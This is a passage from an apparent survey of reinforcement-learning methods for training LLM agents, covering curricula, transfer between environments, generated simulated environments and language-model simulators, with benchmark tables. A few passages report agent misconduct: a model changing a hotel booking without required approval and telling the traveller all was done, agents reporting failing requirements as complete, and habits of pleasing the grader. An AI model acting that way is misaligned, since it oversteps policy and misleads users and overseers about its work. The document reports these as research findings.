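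On SciWorld, the agent improved greatly with training even though it had few early successes to learn from, as the untrained model solved only 1.5% of the tasks. But it solved none of the chemistry-mixing tasks before or after training, while o3 solved 40% of them. The agent also took shortcuts that the success rate doesn't reveal. When told to measure the melting point of water, it twice failed to select the water. It then recalled that ice melts at 0 °C and chose the correct box without measuring anything, and the environment gave it no credit.

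### Which tasks can teach the agent something

GRPO can learn only from groups with mixed outcomes. If the agent solves a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts, they all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability that the outcomes differ is therefore

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 4 | Mixed groups, G = 8 |
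|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 88% | 99% |

The values are symmetrical, so a task the agent solves 95% of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 5% of the time. The untrained model's average success rate in WebArena is about 10%, and at that rate it would learn nothing from roughly two thirds of the groups of four. More attempts help. With 64 attempts, a task at p = 0.05 gives a mixed group 96% of the time, but this takes eight times the computation of a group of eight.

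A rare success has a strong effect. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. The formula assumes that rewards are 0 or 1. An environment that gives partial credit can score two failed attempts differently, so the agent can learn something before it first solves the task.

A difficulty curriculum is meant to keep the agent on tasks in the productive middle of this range. The simplest kind sorts the tasks once, then trains the agent on the easy ones before the hard ones. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this in WebShop, TextCraft, ALFWorld, BabyAI and SearchQA, a question-answering environment with a search engine. They ran the untrained Qwen2.5-7B eight times on each task and used its average score on each to split the tasks into an easy half and a hard half.

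AgentGym-RL reports that training on easy tasks before hard ones works best in most cases, but its results are less clear. In ten comparisons, covering two model sizes in five environments, easy-to-hard training beat random mixing seven times, by up to 3 points, and gave the best score of any training order five times. For the 7B model, training only on the hard half of the tasks was best in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

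The formula helps explain why the hard half was enough. The untrained 7B model averaged between 10% and 48% on the hard test tasks, so they were difficult but not impossible for it. Skills also carried over from easy tasks to hard ones. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7B model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. A task that is too hard at the start can therefore become useful for training later, which a fixed sorting by difficulty doesn't take into account.

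### New tasks from failed ones

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, let the curriculum follow the agent. WebRL trains in phases, and each phase takes its new tasks from the failures of the one before:

1. The agent attempts the current tasks, and a trained judge model decides which attempts succeeded.
2. A language model writes new tasks that resemble the failed ones.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates the agent's chance of success on each new task. WebRL keeps tasks with an estimate between 0.05 and 0.75.
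4. GPT-4o removes tasks that the websites can't support.
5. The agent trains on the remaining tasks, together with successful attempts from earlier phases so that it doesn't forget them.

WebRL's critic screens out the same hopeless and trivial tasks that would give GRPO no signal, although WebRL doesn't compare groups of attempts. WebRL needs a judge because a newly invented task has no program to check the answer, so any systematic error the judge makes becomes part of the training.

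WebRL raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on WebArena-Lite, a cleaned-up subset of WebArena, from 4.8% to 42.4%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 17.6% without WebRL training. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) retested the released WebRL model and reported a score of 38.8%.

A successor, *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), separates writing tasks from choosing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a pool of 1,573 feasible tasks before training. After each phase, a smaller Gemini model finds the tasks in the pool that most resemble the agent's latest failures. The method adds new tasks during training only of kinds that are scarce in the pool, such as map navigation. Developers can more easily check for impossible tasks and overlap with the test when the pool is fixed than when new tasks arrive in every phase.

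### Choosing tasks across many environments

*EnvSched* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on a pool of 2,550 tasks in 51 simulated tool-using environments. Trying every task to find out whether it is productive would use up much of the budget, so the scheduler predicts this from past attempts. At each training step, it picks 64 tasks and the agent attempts each one eight times.

The scheduler is designed to select tasks whose eight rewards will vary. For rewards of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success. This is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds and highest at p = 0.5. The scheduler estimates the variance from a task's earlier rewards, giving recent ones more weight. If a task has little history, it draws on data from similar tasks, including tasks in other environments. For instance, assigning a client to another consultant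 and moving a patient to another hospital bed both require the agent to look up a record, check eligibility, replace one link with another and update whatever depends on it.

Half of each batch goes to the tasks with the highest predicted variance, and the other half goes to the environments and tasks that the agent has seen least. Yang and colleagues tested each half of this rule separately on Qwen3-4B, using two benchmarks outside the training pool: BFCL-v3, which tests tool calling over several turns, and τ-bench, the customer service simulation described earlier.

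| How tasks were chosen | Environments per batch | Mean reward variance | BFCL-v3 | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 25.4 | 36.4 |
| At random | 36.5 | 0.032 | 28.8 | 37.8 |
| High variance only | 34.0 | 0.044 | 29.2 | 38.6 |
| Wide coverage only | 51.0 | 0.036 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| Both | 46.0 | 0.043 | 31.9 | 41.0 |

Choosing only the high-variance tasks gave the strongest training signal by this measure but barely improved on random choice, because the agent kept returning to the same environments. A developer can therefore use the mixed-outcome formula to find tasks the agent can currently learn from, but not to predict whether what it learns will help in other environments.

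The scheduler also saved much computation. With Qwen3-8B, it reached an average of 48.8 on three benchmarks after 40 steps, higher than random task selection reached at any point in 120 steps. Choosing the tasks took about 35 seconds of a 25-minute training step. On the third benchmark, ACEBench-Agent, however, EnvSched did not improve the 8B model's score, which was 58.7 both before training and after 200 steps. Training on random tasks lowered it to 55.3.

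### What transfers to another environment

AgentGym-RL tested its agents in the environments where they had trained, and lists transfer to new environments and tools as an open problem. Xi, Guo and colleagues studied this problem with the same training software. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in one environment at a time, then tested it in all five without further training. The scores below are averages over eight attempts per task, and scores from the training environment are in bold.

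| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training raised the 7B model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment where it was trained and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3B model, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points. About three fifths of the 7B model's 3.4-point gain came from BabyAI, where the untrained model already did well. In ALFWorld and SearchQA, agents trained elsewhere did no better on average than the untrained model.

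Training on SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, the largest transfer gain. Both environments reward good searching, though their interfaces differ. The untrained model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box, which returned many irrelevant products. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and was better at picking them out of the results.

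The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, a loss of 18.3 points. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi, Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list and had trouble choosing valid actions without it. That may be part of the explanation, but the 3B model gained 13 points in WebShop from the same BabyAI training. Its score fell in ALFWorld instead, from 13.2 to 4.5. Developers could hardly have used one model's results to predict where the other's score would fall.

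Feedback from the environment matters too. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, so an agent that starts with the wrong command format gets no hint about the right one. An agent trained in ALFWorld also transferred poorly to SearchQA. In one example, it kept sending almost the same query, while an agent trained in SearchQA made its queries more specific until it found the answer.

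### Training in sequence or on a mixture

An agent can also train in one environment and then another. Xi, Guo and colleagues tried all 20 ordered pairs of environments and found little forgetting. The score in the first environment fell by 2 points on average. An agent that learned WebShop and then TextCraft went from 86.5 to 86.3 in WebShop. The largest loss was 9 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

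They also report that training in the first environment helps the agent in the second, or at least doesn't hinder it, but their full results are a little less favourable. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent scored lower in the second environment than an agent trained only there. The average difference over all 20 pairs was a loss of 2.3 points. The worst case was BabyAI after ALFWorld, where the agent scored 75.6 instead of 88.8.

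Training in a second environment added little to transfer. Averaged over the 20 pairs, agents gained 3.8 points in the three environments they had never seen, compared with 3.4 points after training in one. The order of training could matter a lot, however. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a score of 40.6 in TextCraft, while the reverse order gave 25.0. Xi, Guo and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it the easier starting point, so the better order is again from easy to hard.

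Finally, AgentGym-RL trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks. The two approaches reached similar performance, although training in sequence led to more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Developers can therefore mix the environments they have at the start and add new ones later without starting over. But because all five environments were used for training, the experiment didn't test whether a mixture prepares an agent for an unseen environment.

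### An interface that no simulator contained

A company that trains an agent in a few simulators, then gives it an unfamiliar booking system, should expect only a small benefit from the training, and possibly harm. The agent's simulator scores are little help in predicting which, since the BabyAI agent was excellent in BabyAI. A more informative test is to keep one whole environment out of training and measure the agent there. Even this test may overestimate how well the agent will do on the new system, because all five environments in the study use text and all the agents write a thought and then an action. A system with screenshots or a different command format could be a bigger change.

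Developers can also vary the conventions that an agent might otherwise rely on. They could list the available actions in only some training tasks, or make error messages sometimes helpful and sometimes vague. This would apply domain randomisation to the interface, though Xi, Guo and colleagues did not test it.

The sequential results suggest that training in the new environment itself is a more dependable remedy. Agents first trained elsewhere scored at most 47 on WebShop before training there, and between 80 and 85 afterward. The training environment could be a simulated copy of the new system, or the real system if the agent can repeat a task without doing harm and something can score the result. An agent could safely repeat a flight search, for example, but not a booking. OpenWebRL already trains agents on the open web, running groups of attempts in live browsers.

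Collecting failures from the new system does not by itself make an agent better at new tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tested ReasoningBank, a method that saves lessons from past attempts as notes, on four WebArena sites. The agents then solved 3.5% to 15.4% of the tasks they had failed, but most did no better on new tasks than before, and some did worse. On the forum site, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 11.1% of the tasks it had failed, while its success rate on new tasks dropped from 55.6% to 48.2%.

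Training on more environments may improve transfer more than training on one or two did here. Training on EnvSched's 51 environments raised Qwen3-8B's scores by about 9 points on both BFCL-v3 and τ-bench, neither of which was in the training pool. Both benchmarks use tool calls, as the training environments do, so the agent faced new tools and rules through a familiar kind of interface.

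## Agent World Model and Corecraft: a thousand generated environments or one detailed company

Training on EnvSched's 51 environments helped agents with tools they had never used, but someone has to build the environments, and the hand-built τ-bench has only two. In February 2026, two teams proposed opposite solutions to this shortage. Agent World Model, from the University of North Carolina and the data company Snowflake, has a language model write a thousand small simulated applications. Corecraft, from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, is one simulated computer shop that experts filled with detail.

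### From a name to a working application

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, start from the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 then does most of the writing:

1. **Scenarios.** It invents more applications until there are 1,000. Filters remove near-duplicates and applications that don't revolve around creating, reading, changing and deleting records. The instructions rule out news sites and search engines, because a model can't usefully fake their content.
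2. **Tasks.** It writes ten user requests for each application. Each request has to contain all the details the agent needs, and the user is already logged in.
3. **Database.** It designs the tables that these requests call for and fills them with sample records, so that every request is possible.
4. **Tools.** It specifies the tools, then writes about 2,000 lines of Python to run them. Agents reach the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.
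5. **Checking code.** For each task, it writes a function that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt.

The pipeline runs each part after generating it. If the part crashes, GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. More than 85% of the parts worked on the first attempt. The collection has 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks and 35,062 tools, and the model fees came to less than a dollar per environment.

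### Saving a song in a generated Spotify

One of the generated applications is a simplified Spotify, with 25 database tables and 45 tools. It has playlists, artists, podcasts and a listening history, but no audio. In one task, the user wants "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd added to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The agent lists the available tools, searches for the song, finds the playlist and adds the song to it.

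The checking code then looks up the playlist in both copies of the database. It reports whether the song is there now and was missing before, and lists any other songs the agent added. GPT-5 reads this report and the agent's trajectory and sets the reward, giving 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. A badly formed tool call ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1.

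Wang and colleagues added the judge because faults in generated software can make a fixed check give the wrong result. In one attempt, a fault in the environment kept the database from changing, so a strict check would have failed an agent that had succeeded. In another, a tool-calling error led an agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the wrong copy. The later calls succeeded, so the attempt looked complete, and only the database comparison revealed the mistake. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 55.5 on the tool-calling benchmark BFCLv3 after training with the judge alone, 60.0 with the checking code alone, and 65.9 with both.

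When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments, it found bugs in 74, and these made 14% of the tasks impossible. Many of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. About 4% of training attempts ran into an environment error.

The applications also contain little data. The average one has 35 tools but only 129 records, or about seven per table, so the agent rarely has to search through many records.

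### Scores on outside tests

Limited by their computing budget, Wang and colleagues trained agents on 526 of the environments, with 3,315 tasks. They used GRPO with 16 attempts per task, which meant running 1,024 copies of the applications at once. They then tested the agents on three benchmarks that they had not used to design the environments. BFCLv3 mixes single tool calls with longer tasks, τ²-bench extends τ-bench with a telecom company, and MCP-Universe uses real online services such as maps and financial data.

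They compared their agents with agents trained in two other ways. In the first, GPT-5 invented the tools' replies and no code ran. The second used a smaller collection of generated programs from Renmin University of China, described in *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores, in percent.

| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
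| Replies invented by GPT-5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Of the three, only Agent World Model improved the model on all three benchmarks. Its largest gain, on BFCLv3, came almost entirely from single-turn tasks. The score on multi-turn tasks rose only from 43.9 to 45.0. On tests where no available tool fits and the agent should not call one, the score fell from 76.4 to 70.8, probably because the training rewarded tool use but never refusal. The gain on MCP-Universe was fewer than ten tasks.

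Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the test format. Wang and colleagues made every benchmark accessible through two commands, one that lists the tools and one that calls them, and their own agents had trained with the same commands.

Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare for the same reason. Song and colleagues report that EnvScaler training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3 from 28.9 to 41.9. Wang and colleagues measured 43.9 before the training and 45.0 after it. The two groups' scores for the original model differ by 15 points, which is more than the gain either group reports from the training.

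### Ten environments that hurt and ten that helped

Wang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different numbers of environments. Training on 10 environments made the model much worse, training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it more.

EnvScaler has 191 environments and about 7,000 tasks. Song and colleagues had a model infer applications from existing collections of agent tasks. They tested each application more thoroughly than Agent World Model does, with one model sending 100 valid and invalid requests and another inspecting the results. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger one in these environments. Here, by contrast, the first 20 environments brought the largest gain, and later ones added less. Training on the half of the environments more similar to the test gave nearly the same score as training on the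 less similar half, which suggests that the model learned general habits of tool use.

In *AutoForge*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025) got large gains with only ten environments. Their pipeline, from Alibaba, starts with written descriptions of tools and links those whose outputs can serve as inputs to others. It turns long chains of linked tools into difficult tasks and, like τ-bench, scores the final state of the database. It leaves out attempts that failed because the simulated user made a mistake. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 58.8% to 74.8% on the retail part of τ²-bench.

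AutoForge has 1,078 tasks in its ten environments, while ten Agent World Model environments have at most 100. Having too few tasks could therefore explain some of the damage that Wang and colleagues saw with ten environments. Their larger pools contained more tasks as well as more environments, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two helped. AutoForge's model also had an easier start because it was first trained to imitate successful attempts.

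### One computer shop in detail

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly all of its tasks' difficulty from a single company. The agent works in customer support for Corecraft Computers, a fictional online seller of PC parts. It has 23 tools, fewer than the average Agent World Model application, but the shop has more than 2,500 records, nearly twenty times that application's average. The records fall into 14 types, including orders, warranties, promotions and rules about which parts fit together, and one customer's question may involve several types.

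Some records are incomplete and some timestamps conflict, as in real company data. The search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product. It received ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. An agent can't learn to avoid this mistake in a database with seven rows per table, because no table has enough rows to exceed the limit.

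Domain experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each, which is a list of statements that a good answer must satisfy. One such statement is that the response should point out that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card. A language model checks each statement, and the reward is the fraction that hold:

r = statements satisfied / statements in the rubric

An agent that satisfies four of five statements gets a training reward of 0.8 but fails the task in the evaluation, where all five must hold.

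The team trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. Training made one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The table gives the model's success rates in percent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 150 Corecraft tasks kept out of training | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 |
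| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 |

On the Corecraft tasks, the trained model matched GPT-5.1, which scored 36.9%. The most interesting result is on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in 32 real applications, such as grading coursework or managing servers, that have little to do with selling PC parts. After training, the model solved 19 of these tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It also averaged 33 turns per task instead of 28, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough checking.

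Corecraft attributes this transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of its environment. That is plausible, but the paper reports training only one model on one version of the shop. It leaves comparisons with versions that have fewer records, simpler rubrics or machine-written tasks to future work. The gains could have come from any reasonable set of 1,000 tool-using tasks.

### Whether number or detail does more for transfer

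All of these projects have results on the retail part of τ²-bench, so it is the closest thing to a common measure. The EnvScaler figures below come from Wang and colleagues.

| Training set | Environments | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 41.2 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | Qwen3-14B | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | about 7,000 | Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 49.6 |
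| AutoForge | 10 | 1,078 | Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 74.8 |
| Corecraft | 1 | 1,000 | GLM 4.6 | 68.7 | 76.1 |

The sets with the most environments did not produce the largest gains, but that doesn't show that detail matters more than number. The largest model is more than forty times the size of the smallest, and a model that starts at 69% has less room to improve than one that starts at 34%. The 14-billion-parameter model also trained for only 32 steps, a third of the maximum. Wang and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark and their own two commands.

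The test also suits some training sets better than others because it consists of conversations with a shop's customers. Corecraft simulates a shop's support desk, and AutoForge and EnvScaler both include conversations with a simulated user. Agent World Model gives its agents the full request at the start, so they never practise asking a customer for a missing detail. Toolathlon would be a fairer test of transfer, but Wang and colleagues did not use it.

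Comparing the two approaches directly would require training the same model several times, with the same number of tasks and attempts. One version would get all its tasks from one detailed company, another from hundreds of small applications, and a third from the detailed company with most of its records removed. Without such an experiment, the results support only the narrower conclusion that a single environment can provide a thousand useful tasks if it contains enough material, and that adding environments seems to help most when the existing ones have few tasks. Variety may also strengthen unwanted habits that every environment rewards, such as pleasing the grader.

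Developers may soon not have to choose between many environments and one detailed company. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a generator that builds a whole organisation automatically. It creates employment histories, roles and projects, derives each person's access rights from that history, and then writes the organisation's emails, chats, calendars and files. The generator rejects the whole build if a task refers to a document it can't match to an exact version. Many earlier simulated companies had little of this background. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that some reset for every task and contain only the data the tasks need, with no history of past operations and no differences in what each employee can see.

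### Training on the records an agent leaves behind

Corecraft's judge grades the agent's final response, which can be convincing even when the records contain a mistake. Microsoft built ThinkingBox to catch such cases. ThinkingBox, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), is a set of resettable business systems with simulated users. It checks for both the intended outcome and any side effects. In one example, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field for special requests was still empty.

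*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) uses the same checks as a training reward. In one test, a traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. The open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller everything was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts.

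An agent could also leave a booking alone by doing nothing, so the overall result is better evidence. After training, the model passed 107 of the benchmark's 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, up from 38. If the attempts are independent, even an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing all 20, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance. A company that handles thousands of bookings needs this kind of reliability, but the trained model still failed at least once on 400 tasks.

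### Simulated workdays

Agent World Model's tasks take a strong agent about eight steps on average. The newest workplace simulations are much more demanding. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) gives an agent 56 simulated nine-hour workdays in companies with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. New events arrive during the day, and the agent also has to manage a project with parts that only colleagues can complete. The agent solves a workday only if it meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action.

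Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Of the 18 frontier models tested, 13 solved fewer than 20%. The best agents can therefore complete most of these workdays without supervision. A model fails the whole day if it misses a single duty, so a model with a low score may still have done a lot of useful work.

In software work, the gap between partial and complete success can be wide. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places coding agents in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, who each know some of what the agent has to build. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start raised its test pass rate by about 16 percentage points, but it completed no more assignments. Of the requirements that agents reported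 as complete, 31% failed their tests. Rewards based on the final state of the system, as in ThinkingBox, target this kind of false report.

The simulated colleagues are simplified. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which compares such benchmarks and introduces a new one, notes that ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts that its designers wrote. Scripts make the results easier to reproduce, but a real colleague can forget a request, misunderstand it or answer a different question.

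## DreamGym: a language model as the environment

In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes a program for each application, and the program then responds to everything the agent does. A developer can instead use a language model that reads each of the agent's actions, predicts what a real website or tool would return, and decides at the end whether the task succeeded. This kind of simulator, often called a world model, needs no servers or database. But without code to keep track of the facts, it can contradict itself or accept a purchase that a real shop would reject.

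Chen, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and several universities built DreamGym to train agents in this way (*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, 2025). They argue that an agent can learn from an imperfect copy of a website if its experiences there are varied and its actions have sensible consequences.

### Predicting pages, retrieving examples and proposing tasks

The experience model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, serves as the environment. It writes out its reasoning about the likely result of an action before it produces the next page and reward. It works with simplified text, such as a plain list of products instead of a shop's HTML code. The reward is 1 if the agent has completed the task at the final step, and 0 otherwise.

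To train this model, Chen and colleagues collected trajectories from the environments they wanted to imitate. For WebShop, they used 1,600 human demonstrations and 2,000 trajectories from an oracle agent and random exploration. A stronger language model then explained why each action had led to the next page, and the experience model learned to write the explanation before the page.

The second part, a replay buffer, stores past steps. It starts with recorded data from the original environment and grows as the agent practises. Before each prediction, DreamGym retrieves the stored steps most similar to the current page and action and gives them to the experience model. The recordings provide real pages to imitate, while newer steps keep the examples close to the agent's current behaviour. The experience model generates those newer steps, so its mistakes could carry over into later predictions.

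The third part, the task generator, uses the same model to write harder variations of existing tasks. Like EnvSched, it chooses tasks with high reward variance. A limit on the share of invented tasks keeps the original ones in use. WebRL had to remove invented tasks that its websites couldn't support, but DreamGym can invent a product that the task requires.

All three parts seem to help. The full system scored 63.9% on WebShop. The score fell to 59.2% without the replay buffer, 57.3% without the task generator, and 55.8% without the written reasoning.

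### One search in an imaginary shop

Suppose the agent has to buy black men's trousers in size large for under $50, and it starts by searching for "men's trousers".

1. The experience model receives the task, the search page and the agent's query. There is no earlier history yet.
2. DreamGym adds similar steps from the buffer, perhaps a search for men's shirts and the page that followed.
3. The experience model reasons that the query leaves out the colour, so the results should be broad and probably won't include the right trousers.
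4. It writes a page of ten products with names and prices, none of them a good match.
5. It gives a reward of 0 because the agent hasn't bought anything. The agent reads the page and chooses its next action, perhaps a search for "black men's trousers".

The details are invented, but the reasoning in step 3 follows DreamGym's instructions, which are for the stronger model that writes the explanations to consider whether a query is too vague and whether the results page should contain the target product.

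In the original WebShop, a search engine and a product catalogue determine the results, so a vague query may find the right trousers by luck and a careful one may miss them because of an odd product description. DreamGym tends to return good results for careful queries and poor results for vague ones. This could make good searching easier to learn, but the agent would learn little about the quirks of a particular search engine unless they appear in the recordings.

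### What the improvement guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that training in the simulator can improve the agent in the original environment, under certain conditions. Let π be the policy before an update and π′ the policy after it, and let J be the expected total reward in the original environment. Then

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ G − 4γVδ/(1−γ)² − 2[ ε_R/(1−γ) + 2γRε_P/(1−γ)² ]

G is the estimated gain inside the simulator. The next term is a penalty for changing the policy too much at once. δ is the largest change allowed at any state, measured by KL divergence, R is the largest possible reward, and V is R/(1−γ). The last term is a penalty for the simulator's errors, where ε_R is the largest error in the reward and ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. If G exceeds the sum of the two penalties, the new policy is at least as good as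 the old one in the original environment.

Both errors are worst cases over every state and action. If the simulator always shows the wrong page after just one rare action, ε_P is 1. Even a much smaller error makes the guarantee useless. With γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, an ε_P of 0.01 gives a penalty of 3.6, but an agent can earn at most 1 on a task.

The theorem also assumes that the simplified text contains everything that affects what happens next, which is false if the outcome depends on a hidden database. It requires a strict limit on how much the policy changes at every state, while PPO and GRPO only discourage large changes. Chen and colleagues write that the simulator's errors can be very small in practice, but they don't measure ε_R or ε_P. They had GPT-4o rate 100 trajectories for qualities such as consistency and factual accuracy. The theorem is mainly useful for showing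 that errors in rewards and in the consequences of actions matter, while omissions such as a missing page header don't.

### Results by environment and base model

The main experiment compares three ways of training. The baseline agents train only in the original environment, for 80,000 steps. The DreamGym agents train only in the simulator. DreamGym-S2R (sim-to-real) adds 5,000 steps in the original environment. The table shows success rates in percent.

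| Environment | Base model | GRPO, original | GRPO, DreamGym | GRPO, S2R | PPO, original | PPO, DreamGym | PPO, S2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.2-3B | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
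| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
| WebArena | Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| WebArena | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

The original environments, WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena, are all simulated benchmarks, although the paper calls them "real". The experiment therefore tests transfer from a language-model simulator to a simulator that runs code, and involves no customers or working business.

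Training only in DreamGym worked nearly as well as the baseline in WebShop, scoring 1.7 points lower on average, but was 5.6 points behind in ALFWorld. With GRPO, its ALFWorld scores were also within 2 points of those from imitating 20,000 recorded steps, so the simulated practice may have added little there. In WebShop, the same kind of imitation reached only 32% to 35%.

The paper reports a gain of over 30% on WebArena compared with reinforcement learning in WebArena itself. This gain is relative, and the smallest increase in success rate, from 7.3% to 10.0%, is 37%. In absolute terms, the gains are 2.7 to 7.8 percentage points, or roughly 5 to 13 of the 165 test tasks. The paper also reports success rates above 30% for DreamGym agents on WebArena, but the highest in its results is 14.5%.

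The gain of over 40% for the sim-to-real variant is also relative and holds only on WebArena. On WebShop and ALFWorld, the largest relative gain is 15%, from 65.0% to 75.0%, and the variant did slightly worse than the baseline in three of the twelve comparisons. The short stage in the original environment still added an average of about 7 points to DreamGym's scores on those two benchmarks, compared with less than half a point on WebArena.

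The WebArena baseline was also unusually weak. Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at once, and they reset the websites only after the agent had worked through the whole task set. Some attempts failed to execute, and the automatic checker misjudged some tasks. WebRL trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, on WebArena's websites and reached 42.4% on this test, about four times DreamGym's best score with that model. DreamGym took between a third and a fifth of the baseline's training time, which helps teams without the servers to run WebArena, but training on the websites themselves can work much better.

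The claim that the sim-to-real variant uses under 10% of the baseline's external data excludes the data used to train the simulator. The sim-to-real stage uses 6% of the baseline's 80,000 steps, but the simulator was trained on 3,600 WebShop trajectories, which add about 36,000 steps if each has the typical ten. Counting these, the variant used about half as much external data as the baseline. Many of the recordings already existed, though, and a simulator trained on 10,000 recorded steps could still train an agent to above 50% in WebShop.

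### Simia and the invented customer

DreamGym's simulator needs training for each environment. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this training by prompting a general reasoning model with tool descriptions, the required reply format and an example trajectory, called a seed. The system, Simia, comes from Microsoft and two universities.

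In one example, an agent requests the profile of user nina_cho_7712 from an airline tool. The seed trajectory contains no such profile, so the model reasons that it should make up a plausible one and returns an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. These details exist only in the text of the conversation, so there is no database to inspect when the task ends.

Simia uses the simulator in two ways. In the first, GPT-5 or o4-mini writes complete new trajectories in one pass, including the user's requests, the agent's thoughts and the tools' replies, and the agent learns to imitate them. This turned about 5,000 seeds from airline and retail tasks into 90,000 trajectories, and 76 seeds from office tasks into 30,000. In the second, the agent trains by reinforcement learning while o4-mini responds to each action and judges the final result. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B,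 in percent.

| Test | Before training | Imitating the seeds | Imitating simulated trajectories | Followed by simulated RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
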